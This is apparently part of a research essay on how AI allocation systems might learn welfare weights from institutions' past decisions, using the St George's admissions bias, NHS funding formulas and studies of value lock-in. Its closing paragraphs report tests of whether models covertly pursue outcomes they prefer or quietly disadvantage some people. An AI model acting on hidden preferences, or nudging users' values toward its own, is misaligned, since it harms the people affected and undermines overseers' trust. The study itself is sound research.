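**Taking the latest decision** respects an institution's right to change its mind, as Mexican officials did when they replaced PROGRESA's 1999 score in 2003. It also tells the system's users clearly where the weights came from. However, it gives control to whoever won most recently, and a reason to rush changes through before a developer collects the data. It also can't settle disagreements between policies in force at the same time. American regulatory guidance and the American tax schedule are both official policy, and a more recent amendment is a poor reason to prefer one over the other.

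**Using only decisions made under fair procedures** would mean, for example, learning from cases where officials heard the people affected, published their reasons and allowed an appeal. This is attractive because people who disagree about welfare weights can often agree on what a fair hearing is. But the test may not be neutral in practice. OMB took public comments before it revised Circular A-4 in 2023, and a later executive order had the revision revoked without requiring a new comment period. A developer who cared most about consultation would keep the 2023 weights, while one who cared most about elections might accept the new president's decision to drop them. A strict test also leaves fewer decisions to learn from, and a fair hearing does little for people whom institutions never counted.

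**Keeping the whole range** means running the system with each institution's weights, much as the precaution suggested for PROGRESA runs it with every plausible set of weights. If the weight on someone at half the median income could be anything from 1 to 2.64, a regulation that gives them $1 is worthwhile if it costs a median earner less than $1, and not if it costs more than $2.64. The choice of weight matters only for costs in between. This seems the best of the four options if the developer includes only institutions with some authority over the matter. Including every government in the cross-country study would make the range too wide to settle much.

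The disputed cases still have to be decided. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) discusses how to decide when the evidence narrows the facts only to a range. One approach is to minimise maximum regret, where regret is how far a choice falls short of the best one. Manski has shown that a planner who is unsure which of two treatments is better can do this by giving each treatment to part of the population.

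To apply the idea to disputed weights, suppose that an agency can spend its budget on a project that brings $1 to people on half the median income, on one that brings $1.50 to median earners, or on a mix of the two. Median earners have a weight of 1. If the poorer group's weight is also 1, spending the whole budget on its project gives up 0.50 in weighted benefit. If its weight is 2.64, spending the whole budget on the other project gives up 1.14. The agency minimises its maximum regret by spending about 70 percent of the budget on the poorer group's project.

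But we could instead fix the poorer group's weight at 1 and let the median earner's vary from 0.38 to 1. The ratios between the weights stay the same, yet the poorer group's share falls to about 46 percent. The method was designed for uncertain facts and a single agreed measure of welfare. When the weights themselves are in dispute, someone has to choose the unit for comparing losses, and no institution's record contains that choice.

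## Testing whether past injustice becomes the target

An institution can have the right to make a decision and still make it unjustly. A developer who learns welfare weights from its record can pass the injustice on in four ways. The institution may have cared less about some people, in which case the system copies their low weight as if it were a considered value. Earlier neglect may have distorted the data on how much those people would gain. Some people may be missing from the record altogether. Once the system is in use, its own decisions may enter the record and seem to confirm the weights it started with.

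### The admissions program at St George's

The best-known case of copied weights comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a computer program to take over choosing applicants for interview. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, describes how he studied the admissions staff's choices and adjusted the program to match them. By 1979 its scores had a 90 to 95 percent correlation with the selection panel's gradings, and by 1982 it was doing all the initial selection.

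The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants with non-European names got worse scores than white men with the same qualifications. The school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its roughly 2,000 applicants a year purely because of their sex or racial origin. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program only reproduced the bias already in the selectors' decisions.

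Collier (2020), in *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder*, describes how the bias came to light. A senior committee had reviewed the program before the school adopted it and seen nothing wrong. In 1984 William Evans, a junior administrator, complained that it discriminated, and his manager told him to keep the matter confidential. In November 1986 Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, happened to walk past Evans's open door while Evans was using the program, and noticed questions about sex and ethnicity on the screen. He asked Evans to enter one applicant as a white man and then as a non-white woman, with everything else unchanged. The score rose from 19 to 37, and because higher was worse, only the man would have got an interview. Franglen then came in and replied "It used to be worse" when Collier told him that the program was illegal.

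Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's race discrimination law. In February 1988 the Commission found that the school had directly discriminated on racial grounds. The school scrapped the program, offered places to three applicants it had rejected, and tried to contact others. Times Higher Education's *Figure it out* reports that the school said it had no idea the program used race. If Collier's account is right, Evans's manager knew, though many of the staff probably didn't.

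The selectors might have held mistaken beliefs instead of caring less about some applicants. Lowry and Macpherson consider two such excuses, that women may take time off to raise children and that some overseas doctors speak poor English. They answer the first by arguing that hospitals should provide childcare instead of turning women away. They dismiss the second for St George's, because everyone who applied on the standard form would have had good English. The program contained none of this reasoning and gave some applicants worse scores whatever the selectors had been thinking.

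Franglen's measure of success would also have counted corrections of the panel's bias as errors. If that bias kept 60 people from getting interviews, up to 60 others got interviews in their place. An unbiased program would therefore have disagreed with the panel about up to 120 of the 2,000 applicants, or 6 percent. A developer who judges a model only by how well it predicts past decisions will prefer the biased version.

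### How neglect can hide a bias

Collier could find the bias by changing two entries and keeping everything else about the applicant the same. A bias is harder to find once it has affected the data on how much people would gain.

Suppose that an aid agency can help only one of two families. Family A would gain 4 units and family B would gain 6, but the agency helps A. By the same reasoning as in the clinic example,

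$$4w_A \ge 6w_B, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{w_A}{w_B} \ge 1.5$$

The agency appears to favour A. Now suppose that it has neglected B's district for years. It has few staff there, they visit each family briefly, and they notice only half of what a family would gain. They record B's gain as 3:

$$4w_A \ge 3w_B, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{w_A}{w_B} \ge 0.75$$

Equal weights now seem to fit, and an auditor who relied on the agency's records would find no favouritism.

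If a developer then built a system with equal weights and the same records, it would help a family in B's district over one in A's only when the B family's recorded gain was larger, which means its true gain would have to be more than twice as large. In practice, the system would count A's district twice as heavily as B's, even though its published weights were equal.

Neglect can also reduce what people really gain. If B's district has no pharmacy, a course of treatment may do only half as much good there, and 3 would be the correct figure, so measuring more carefully would not help B. Someone would have to decide whether to count the gain as it is or as it would be if the district had a pharmacy.

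England's health service faces unmet need on a national scale. NHS England's *Technical guide to allocation formulae and convergence for 2026/27 allocations* (2025) describes the statistical formula (not an AI system) that sets a fair share of the budget for each integrated care board, a local body that pays for care. The formula estimates need mostly from past use. For hospital care, its largest component, researchers calculated what each registered patient's care had cost in 2018/19 and looked for characteristics that predicted the cost, of which age and earlier diagnoses mattered most. A person who needed care but never received it adds nothing to the cost, and may also have no diagnosis on file because the diagnoses come from hospital admissions.

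NHS England makes two corrections. The first treats every area as if it had average access, because some areas use less care when hospitals are far away or have few beds. This does not correct for people who stay away for other reasons, such as distrust or language. NHS England acknowledges that measuring need by use "will not necessarily fully capture needs that are not being met", so the second correction distributes part of the money according to avoidable mortality, the rate of deaths that prevention or timely treatment could have avoided. This part makes up 10.2 percent of the weighting for the boards' core services, 15 percent for GP services and 5 percent for specialised services. The independent committee that advises on the formula could not find evidence for how large these percentages should be, so they are a matter of judgement.

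The size of these adjustments matters a great deal. Suppose there are only two areas, with equal populations and equal needs, but people in one area use 20 percent less care because staff often turn them away. A formula based on use alone would give that area 44 percent of the money. To receive half, it would need about 99 percent of the money in the 10.2 percent adjustment. A much smaller adjustment would be enough if staff turned away fewer people, but records of use don't show how many they turned away.

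The *Technical Annex on the Foundation Formula*, from the ministry for local government (MHCLG), describes a similar formula for English councils. Officials estimate councils' need for services such as waste collection from what the councils spent between 2021 and 2024. Among the councils responsible for the more local services, each extra point on a deprivation index was associated with about £1.50 more spending per resident. Officials treat that relationship as a measure of need, but if councils in deprived areas spent little because they had little money, £1.50 is too low. Deprivation and the number of daytime visitors together explain only about 17 percent of the variation in these councils' spending, so other influences, including past underfunding, could explain much of the rest.

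### People missing from the record

Many records cover only the people an institution dealt with. NHS England's formula starts from the lists of patients registered with GPs. The advisory committee considered an adjustment for unregistered people but did not recommend one, because there are no reliable data on how many there are in each area or what care they need. An area therefore gets no money specifically for them, so their weight in the formula is zero even though nobody decided that it should be.

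A table of implied weights will not show that some people are missing from the data, because those people have no row in it. The weights on everyone else might still be equal.

A group given a low weight can also end up with no help at all. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two common ways of allocating scarce help. An agency can rank groups and serve each one fully before moving on to the next, or it can reserve a fixed share for each group. Suppose two groups have 100 members each, and the agency either ranks the favoured group first or reserves two thirds of the places for it.

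| Places available | Ranking: favoured group served | Ranking: other group served | Shares: favoured group served | Shares: other group served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 110 | 100% | 10% | 73% | 37% |
| 100 | 100% | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| 60 | 60% | 0% | 40% | 20% |

With 150 places the methods give the same result. As places become scarce, the favoured group's relative advantage stays at two to one under fixed shares but grows without limit under ranking, until the other group gets nothing. Moon and Guha prove this in a deliberately simple model, but an AI system that ranks people by weight times gain works in much the same way. If everyone would gain the same amount, giving one group a weight 1 percent lower ranks all its members below everyone else.

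Once an agency gives a group nothing, it stops learning how much the group's members would gain, and they may stop applying. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) classifies the ways automated decisions can affect the data used for later ones. In one, the decisions change how many people from each group apply, and a group may disappear from the pool of candidates. A developer who trained the next system on that pool might conclude that the group had no interest in the help.

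### Decisions that return as evidence

A system's decisions can also confirm its own weights. Suppose that a developer's original evidence puts the weight on one group, relative to another, somewhere between 1.2 and 3. The developer picks 2. The system now helps a member of the first group, A, whenever twice A's gain is more than the gain of B, who belongs to the second group. A year later, the record includes these decisions:

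| A's gain | B's gain | Who gets help | Implied weight on A relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | A | At least 1.5 |
| 4 | 7.8 | A | At least 1.95 |
| 4 | 8.2 | B | At most 2.05 |
| 4 | 10 | B | At most 2.5 |

An economist who analysed this record would put the ratio between 1.95 and 2.05, and more decisions would narrow the range further around 2. The estimate looks far more precise than the original one, but it adds no information about what the institution values. If the developer had picked 1.3, the same analysis would have produced an equally precise estimate around 1.3.

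Having officials approve each decision does not help if they usually accept what the system recommends. Even officials who change their minds may have little effect. Suppose they come to believe that both groups should count equally, but they make only one decision in ten themselves. Each year the developer resets the ratio to a geometric average over all that year's decisions, including the system's. The ratio falls from 2 to 1.87 after one year and is still about 1.5 after five.

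*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) studies a similar delay in people who rely on AI assistants. It simulates 1,000 users, each with an assistant that kept a running average of the user's past values and drew the user back towards it. The users also learned from each other and from the conditions around them. When conditions changed, users with a more influential assistant adapted less well and took longer to recover from sudden changes. After one very large change, weakly influenced users recovered quickly, while strongly influenced users remained badly adapted. The strongly influenced users kept using their assistants heavily because the assistants' values still matched their own.

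In the simplest version of the model, with one user and steadily changing conditions, the user's values lag behind by this number of time steps:

$$\frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda\,w}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's influence, $\lambda$ is how quickly it updates its picture of the user, and $w$ is how quickly the user learns from conditions. With the simulation's usual values of 0.1 for $\lambda$ and 0.05 for $w$, the lag is 20 steps if the assistant has no influence, 40 if $\alpha$ is 0.1, and 120 if $\alpha$ is 0.5. If the assistant with $\alpha$ of 0.5 updated five times as fast, the lag would fall from 120 steps to 40.

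These results follow largely from the assumption that assistants draw people towards their past values. Some evidence suggests that AI can influence people's values. For example, in a randomised experiment cited by Tomašev and colleagues, writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. The model behind these results also assumes that the best values suit current conditions. By its standard, someone who resisted prejudice in a prejudiced society would be badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that such resistance can be morally necessary.

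In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for feedback between people and language models, both in theory and in real conversations. In their mathematical model, many people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown number. The system learns from the people's opinions, and the people treat its answer as independent evidence, so they count their own opinions twice. With 100 people, the group becomes confident in a false answer if the people and the system each trust the other's opinion just over a tenth as much as their own.

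They then simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, starting from opinions real people had posted on Reddit about four topics. In each round, the simulated people consulted an authority that was really summarising the group's own opinions. On all four topics, the group converged near one extreme. Real people may be harder to sway, and they meet evidence from outside the group.

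To study real conversations, Qiu and colleagues used about 838,000 chats from some 167,000 users of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. They measured how varied the users' messages were on moral, political and religious matters. By their main measure, the trend turned downwards each time a new version of a model replaced the old one, as it would if models were learning from users and feeding their opinions back to them. Over the longer term, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. In a separate analysis of the most active users, all six measures of variety fell, but only two did so by a statistically significant amount. Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary, which seems right.

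The risk for welfare weights is easier to establish, because it arises whenever a system learns from a record that contains its own decisions, even if AI changes no one's mind. Developers can check for this by noting who made each decision and whether that person had seen a recommendation. They can then re-estimate the weights using only decisions that people made unaided. If the apparently precise estimate of 2 returns to a range from 1.2 to 3, the extra precision came from the system.

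### Four tests for inherited injustice

In Collier's check, the simplest test for unequal treatment, an auditor changes only a person's group and sees whether the outcome changes. This can miss bias that enters through other details, such as a postcode, so an auditor should also estimate the weight that the decisions imply for each group's interests. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, prove that any set of decisions by a machine-learning classifier is the best choice under some set of welfare weights, and they suggest using those weights to judge whether the decisions are fair. They also show that forcing a statistic such as the error rate to be more equal between groups can leave both groups worse off, so examining the weights may be more useful than relying on such statistics alone.

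This test requires data about groups. Leaving race off the application form did not protect anyone at St George's, and the Commission recommended adding it so that schools could monitor their decisions. Without knowing how many people with non-European names had applied, nobody could tell whether the school was treating them fairly. The overall numbers had been reassuring, because 12 percent of the school's students had such names, compared with 5 percent at Westminster Medical School.

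An auditor also needs to know which characteristics may affect the weights, and Björkegren and colleagues require a policy's designers to state them. Staff at St George's would have struggled to defend listing surnames. But a low weight is not conclusive evidence of injustice, since the weight on indigenous households in PROGRESA changed sign depending on how researchers measured gains.

A gap in outcomes also doesn't prove that the selectors were unfair. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) models selection for limited places when the results affect the next generation's chances. Gaps between groups can appear and persist even if the groups start out equal and the selection rule is fair. Gaps can also return after closing, so passing a test once is not enough.

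The auditor needs an estimate of people's benefit that past neglect has not distorted. A randomised pilot can provide one, as it did for PROGRESA. Avoidable mortality provides a partial estimate for NHS England, because officials register a death whether or not the person ever saw a doctor.

If no independent measure exists, the auditor can calculate how wrong the record would have to be to change the conclusion. In the example of the two families, equal weights fit the agency's decision only if B's true gain is at most 4. The recorded gain was 3, so the conclusion holds if the staff missed no more than a quarter of B's true gain. People who know the district could judge whether the staff are likely to have missed more.

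The auditor should ask the people whom the rule puts last what they think of it, and report their answers separately, because a survey of the general public can hide their views. If 95 percent of respondents think a small group should have half the normal weight, and the other 5 percent, who belong to the group, think it should have the full weight, the median answer is one half.

These answers need interpreting too, because people who have long gone without help may ask for very little, and people who benefit from a bias may sincerely defend it. After Collier reported St George's, he heard claims that the school would now be overrun by poor-quality ethnic minority students. Where the implied weights conflict with the views of those who lose out, there is reason to look more closely, though the conflict doesn't show who is right.

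To find groups missing from an institution's record, the auditor can compare it with a count that someone else made, such as a census or a charity's list of people sleeping rough. The auditor has to compare each group separately, because errors can cancel out in the total. NHS England notes that GP lists leave out some residents but also include people who have moved abroad. If a list includes 1,000 people who have left and omits 1,000 homeless people, the total will look right. Where nobody has counted a group, the auditor should say so instead of treating it as having no members.

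### When recovering weights exposes injustice

Despite these problems, there is still a reason to recover weights from past decisions: doing so can expose injustice that would otherwise stay hidden. Before St George's had a program, its bias was spread across many private judgements, and a selector could always find some other reason for rejecting an applicant. Lowry and Macpherson write that people had long suspected discrimination in medicine, and that the Commission had now proved it. Collier has said that St George's was different because the effect of racism there had been "quantified".

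This reply is right when the data identify the group concerned, someone has measured people's gains independently, and people outside the institution can see the results and act on them. Without independent measurements, recovering the weights can make matters worse, because the agency that recorded B's gain as 3 could publish its apparently equal weights as proof that it was fair.

The difficulty at St George's was getting access to the program. For years, Collier had seen a handwritten number on applicants' forms and suspected that it decided who got an interview. He wrote four letters to the dean about how the school selected students and got one reply, which did not answer his question. The dean told him he would not understand the program. The program had been biased since the school adopted it, but nothing changed until someone saw the screen, recognised what it meant and went to an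 outside body with legal powers.

The reply is also a better argument for auditing a set of weights than for using them. The St George's program made the bias provable, but over four years it may also have denied as many as 240 people an interview. The selection panel would probably have rejected many of them too, but the school could have found the same bias by analysing the panel's old decisions, without using the program to reject anyone.

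## Deciding how an AI system should use the recovered weights

The record at St George's was more useful for exposing bias than for choosing students, but an AI system that shares out scarce help still needs weights. A developer who refuses to take them from institutions will have to take them from a survey, a philosophical theory or her own opinions. Those sources have problems too, so the case for deferring to institutions is worth considering.

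### The case for deference

In *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, Lockwood and Weinzierl (2016) complain that economists who judge a policy have to act as moral philosophers. One alternative, they write, is to "take our normative cues from society" by recovering welfare weights from real policy choices. They applied the inverse-optimum method to American federal income taxes from 1979 to 2010 to do this.

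The main attraction of using the recovered weights is their democratic authority, since voters choose the legislators who set taxes but not the staff of an AI company. Lockwood and Weinzierl think the income tax is a promising place to look for the public's values, because Americans argue about it constantly and the top rate is often an issue in presidential elections. A lobby would also find the income tax harder to capture than an obscure subsidy.

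Their results make this argument harder to accept. With an elasticity of taxable income of 0.3, a dollar for the richest 1 percent counted more than 0.6 times as much as a dollar spread evenly over the population in 1990, 2000 and 2010. Economists usually assume a far lower weight. If a dollar does half as much good for someone with twice the income, a dollar for the average top earner in 2007 would have counted only 3.9 percent as much as one for the median family.

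Lockwood and Weinzierl conclude that three plausible beliefs cannot all be true: that the implied weights reflect what the public wants, that the public's idea of how people respond to taxes is close to the researchers' estimates, and that a dollar for the very rich should count for almost nothing. Someone who rejects only the second must suppose that Americans thought the elasticity of that response was between about 1 and 1.4, when the best estimates run from 0.12 to 0.4. Lockwood and Weinzierl found no evidence that anyone thought so.

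Lockwood and Weinzierl also looked for signs that tax policy ignores the public. Only about 35 percent of Americans believed that the political process reflects the interests of average citizens, and from 1992 to 2014 a clear majority told Gallup that upper-income people paid too little tax. But when they asked 200 people Gallup's question online, that answer was much less common among those who had first seen how much federal income tax each income group pays. Lockwood and Weinzierl could not tell whether most Americans were content with the tax schedule or lacked the influence to change it.

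Even a perfectly representative legislature has authority over its decisions, not over the weights an economist infers from them. For example, legislators who vote for a tax schedule have not voted for hospitals to rank patients by the weights inferred from it.

A second argument is that institutions may know things that nobody has written down. A nurse who always sees certain patients first may have learned that they get worse quickly, and an algorithm could learn the habit without the reason for it. Lockwood and Weinzierl suggest that the public may also have noticed long-run effects of taxes that studies cannot isolate, or may hold priorities that deserve more respect than philosophers give them. But a habit is likely to contain knowledge only if people find out when it goes wrong. A nurse can see her patients get worse, but a tax official will never observe that a poor person's dollar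 should have counted for more. The argument therefore gives more reason to trust an institution's beliefs about who will benefit than to trust its weights.

People also plan around existing practice. A charity that knows how a council ranks bids can decide whether to apply, and new weights would upset its plans. But implied weights are not always stable enough to plan around. When the 1986 US tax reform cut the top rate from 50 to 28 percent, the implied weight on high earners jumped. Under the 2010 weights, Americans would have given up 4.3 percent of three decades' growth to have had it shared in proportion to income, about a third of what they would have given up under the 1980 weights. A developer who wants to be predictable could publish a set of weights, whatever their source, and seldom change them.

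Finally, deference might stop developers from imposing their own views on millions of people, a concern similar to Lockwood and Weinzierl's appeal to economists' traditional humility. But it restrains a developer only if she publishes her method before she sees the weights and lets outsiders repeat the analysis. She still chooses the institution, the years, the elasticity and the unit of benefit, so she could otherwise try several combinations and keep the result she liked.

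### From what was done to what ought to be done

All of these arguments need a moral premise because, as David Hume argued, we cannot derive what ought to be from facts alone. For a clinic's AI system, the premise might be that the system ought to weigh patients' interests as the clinic has. That could be true, but someone has to argue for it from the clinic's authority, expertise or fairness.

A new judge follows precedent, even without believing it is always right, because similar cases should have similar outcomes and a higher court can correct mistakes. If no court could ever overturn a precedent, the judge would have less reason to follow it. An AI system that copies an institution's weights often has no equivalent of a higher court to correct its mistakes.

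Korinek and Balwit warn that imposing a bad welfare function does harm even when the person imposing it has the best intentions. They describe an altruist who runs an AI system for everybody's benefit, according to what he perceives as society's preferences. If he has misread those preferences, or if they change, he becomes a dictator, and the risk is greatest where no democratic process can correct him. The warning applies to a developer who copies a government's weights as well as to one who invents her own, because copied weights that were accurate when estimated may be wrong two elections later.

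### Copying the weights

The simplest design estimates an institution's weights and applies them. To defend it, a developer would have to show that:

- the institution has authority over the decisions that the system will make;
- its staff expected roughly the gains that researchers later measured;
- they were pursuing people's interests and not votes or a quiet life;
- they treated the groups involved fairly;
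- the estimated weights hold up across plausible models.

A library that automates its own laptop lending might come close, especially if borrowers can complain to a librarian, but a national benefits agency probably would not.

Copying the recovered weights is dangerous because its failures look like successes, as they did at St George's. It also applies one office's habits to everyone the system serves.

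Choices also don't show the reasons behind them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who puts career before relationships. The choices look the same whether they come from ambition or social pressure, so a model of them is a poor guide to what the person would want without the pressure.

A developer who uses implied weights only as prices, as Hendren does, can avoid most of these demands.

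### Revising the weights with the people affected

A more cautious developer could treat the implied weights as a first draft and ask people to correct them. The corrections might be large. The residents surveyed about PROGRESA slightly favoured indigenous households, while the 1999 poverty score implied the opposite.

Surveys record quick opinions, so some researchers prefer methods that make people think first. Edelman and colleagues describe one such method, Moral Graph Elicitation, developed by Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews each participant about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply. Some participants first wanted to quote the Bible to her but came to care about whether she could talk to a trusted mentor. Participants then judge whether someone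 would become wiser by moving from one consideration to another, and an algorithm uses these judgements to find the considerations the group regards as wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own consideration did not win.

That figure is impressive for such a divisive subject, but the participants were discussing how a chatbot should talk to someone, and none of them stood to lose a flat or a hospital bed. People may be less willing to call a process fair when it has just moved them down a waiting list.

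This design makes sense if the participants include the people who would lose most, know where the draft came from and can reject it. It fails if they merely adjust a number they are given. It can also fail if an analyst averages the draft with the participants' decision. Suppose the draft counts A twice as much as B, and a citizens' panel decides they should count equally. If the analyst treats these ratios as two measurements of the same thing and takes their geometric mean, A will still count about 1.41 times as much as B, and past practice will keep half its influence even though the panel rejected it.

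If developers simulate the public instead of consulting it, the resulting preferences have no democratic authority, because no citizen took part, and a simulated poor family has nothing to lose and cannot object. *Utility Engineering* does provide good evidence that developers can move a model's choices towards a target. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members were language models playing people with profiles from US census data. The trained model agreed with the assembly's majority on 90.6 percent of test questions, up from 73.2 percent.

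### Acting only where the range agrees

A system can also use the evidence without settling on a single figure. Korinek and Balwit point out that people who cannot agree on a complete ranking of options may still agree on part of it. For example, nearly everyone might prefer one option to two others but disagree about the order of those two. A socially aligned system, in their sense, never contradicts the part people agree on. Where people disagree, society may let operators choose, or it may need political institutions to settle the disagreement.

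Implied weights can define a similar partial ranking. Suppose that option X gives A 3 units of benefit and B 1, while option Y gives A 1 and B 4. X is better if

$$3w_A + w_B > w_A + 4w_B, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{w_A}{w_B} > 1.5$$

If the evidence is consistent with any ratio from 1 to 2, it does not settle the choice between X and Y, because Y wins by 5 to 4 at a ratio of 1 and X wins by 7 to 6 at a ratio of 2. The system should then refer the choice to an accountable body rather than pick the middle of the range. An accountable body is made up of people who have authority over the matter, give reasons, and can lose their positions or have their decisions overturned.

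Many choices would not need a referral. Keep X as it is and change only what Y gives B:

| Benefit to B from Y | Ratio above which X is better | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | Chooses X |
| 3.5 | 1.25 | Refers the choice |
| 4 | 1.5 | Refers the choice |
| 4.5 | 1.75 | Refers the choice |
| 6 | 2.5 | Chooses Y |

The body's choice of X in the original case narrows the range to between 1.5 and 2 only if its members were weighing A's interests against B's. If they chose X because Y would have broken a contract, the range should stay as it was.

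The design depends on the range containing the right ratio, and a range of past decisions is not the same as Korinek and Balwit's social agreement. If every institution behind the range neglected B, the right ratio might be 0.5. In a case where Y gives B 2.5, the system would then choose X without asking anyone, even though Y would be better. A wider range would avoid some of these mistakes, but the system would have to ask people about more cases.

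Referrals also have drawbacks. An ambulance dispatcher can't wait for a committee, so the committee would have to set a default in advance. A committee that receives 2,000 cases a day will soon start approving whichever option is listed first. It would do better to rule on kinds of cases and publish its reasons. For instance, it could rule that A's group counts 1.6 times as much as B's for emergency housing until the end of next year.

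### Keeping the weights for audits

The least ambitious design uses the implied weights only to audit decisions, not to make them. It can work even if the institution was unfair or unwise. Lockwood and Weinzierl observe that even if tax policy ignores the public's will, the implied weights still measure how far the people who control the policy have moved it from more representative views. An audit does need a sound estimate of what each group stood to gain, as the tests for inherited injustice do, and someone with the power to act on the findings.

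Using past decisions only for audits still leaves the developer without weights to give the system. She may fall back on whatever weights her training method produces, and those could be worse than the institution's.

For most public uses, the range seems the best of these designs, combined with a regular audit of whether its endpoints are unjust. Copying is defensible mainly for small decisions that people can easily reverse. Public revision works well alongside the range because a panel can set or move the endpoints.

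### Building the weights into a model

Once somebody has chosen the weights, a developer has to train a model that follows them. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how to do this under one strong assumption: that each person's utility is a weighted sum of measurable features of an option, such as how far a food donation has to travel. They summarise everything a model does in use by a list of numbers, $\psi$, which they call its impact. Roughly, it records how much more of each feature the model delivers than random choices would. If $\theta_n$ lists how much person $n$ cares about each feature, that person's welfare is

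$$U_n = \theta_n \cdot \psi$$

Welfare is a simple function of a model's impact but a complicated function of the model's internal settings. The developer can therefore use standard methods to find the best impact for a given set of weights, then work back to the settings that produce it.

The same approach can guarantee people a minimum level of welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that adding this guarantee is equivalent to giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum. If person $n$ started with weight $w_n$, the system acts as if the weight were $w_n + \eta_n$, where $\eta_n$ is zero for people who don't need the guarantee.

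For example, suppose A and B have equal weights and a system faces two equally common kinds of question. On the first kind, if the system gives A's preferred answer, A gains 4 units and B loses 3, compared with answering at random. On the second, if it gives B's preferred answer, B gains 2 and A loses 1. The opposite answers have the opposite effects. To maximise the total, the system always gives A's preferred answer on the first kind and B's on the second, so over one question of each kind, A gains 3 and B loses 1.

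A floor can be added so that B must not lose anything compared with random answers. The best the system can then do is give A's preferred answer to the first kind of question only five times in six. A gains 1.67, B breaks even, and the total falls from 2 to 1.67. A system that gave B a weight of 1.33 might do the same, because at that weight the two answers to the first kind of question are equally good. A committee that finds it hard to argue about weights might find it easier to agree that nobody should end up worse off than under random answers.

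Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that, in their model, ordinary training on pooled human feedback has the same expected effect on welfare as answering each question by picking one of the people who gave feedback at random and following that person's choice. This holds if users ask the same mix of questions that the developer trained on. The weights then depend on who joined the pool, so a developer who declines to choose weights leaves the choice to whoever recruited the participants.

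They illustrated the methods with data on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. The chatbot data covered 2,387 people. Some of them fared worse than they would have with random answers, both when the weighted total was maximized and under ordinary feedback training. Floors removed these losses, but the stricter the floor, the lower the average welfare. Most of that drop came from protecting a small number of people. In the kidney and food data, people mostly wanted the same things and differed in how strongly they wanted them, so there was less conflict.

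These results are calculations from recorded preferences, not tests of a deployed system. The chatbot analysis reduced each response to 15 features, so a floor protects people only against harms that those features capture. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the weights and floors give power to whoever sets them, but leave open who should set them.

### Checking the finished system

Training can miss its target, so someone should infer weights from the system's own choices, just as economists infer them from a clinic's. Hu and Chen did this for classifiers in 2019, when most of the systems that allocated jobs and loans were classifiers. At the best allocation, they showed, a person's implied weight is inversely proportional to what that person would gain from a little more of the good:

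$$w_i = \frac{k}{m_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is the gain and $k$ is a constant that depends on the budget. The formula works for goods a planner can divide finely, such as money. For yes-or-no decisions, Hu and Chen replace $m_i$ with the whole gain from a yes, which makes the formula nearly useless for an audit. If a loan would bring A 4 and B 2, the formula gives B twice A's weight whichever of them gets the loan, because it picks the weights that make the two choices equally good. An auditor learns more from inequalities. Lending to A implies that A's weight is at least half of B's, and lending to B implies that it is at most half.

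A developer could test the range design with the cases in the table above. As the benefit to B rises from 2 to 6, the system should first choose X, then refer the case, then choose Y. If it never refers a case, or if the switching points move when the two people swap names, its training has failed.

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 language models in a similar way for *Utility Engineering*, using 500 outcomes. The largest models were quite consistent, with fewer than 1 percent of their choices among three outcomes forming a cycle like the one in the clinic's three-doctor committee.

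It is less clear whether the resulting exchange rates between lives describe anything stable. The prompt presented the options as "observations about the state of the world" and demanded a one-letter answer, so a model might have reacted to what each observation suggested about the world as well as to the lives at stake. In a comment quoted in the online discussion *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, Mazeika said that letting models reason before answering brought the rates much closer to 1. An auditor should therefore let a system reason during testing if it will do so when deployed.

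The setting in which a model is tested also affects how it weighs people's interests. Trhlik and colleagues found that a bare question with no surrounding task, the usual format in such tests, was among the more unusual of their five settings and so is not a neutral baseline. Models' rankings of human lives were among the least stable across settings, and the rate at which a model traded money for a life typically varied by a factor of 1.89. A hospital that buys a triage assistant should therefore test it on triage forms.

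*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether such preferences affect how hard models work. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities that predicted 94.4 percent of seven models' further choices. They then told the models that if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving lives in one country. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the models were simply urged to do well, judges preferred the resulting work in 76.8 percent of comparisons.

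This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who worries that models secretly pursue the outcomes they rank highly. It is less reassuring for an allocator, because its choices themselves affect people. It also means that auditors cannot use choice tests to predict everything a system will do. A system that picks fairly between two applicants might still write a weaker summary of one applicant's case.

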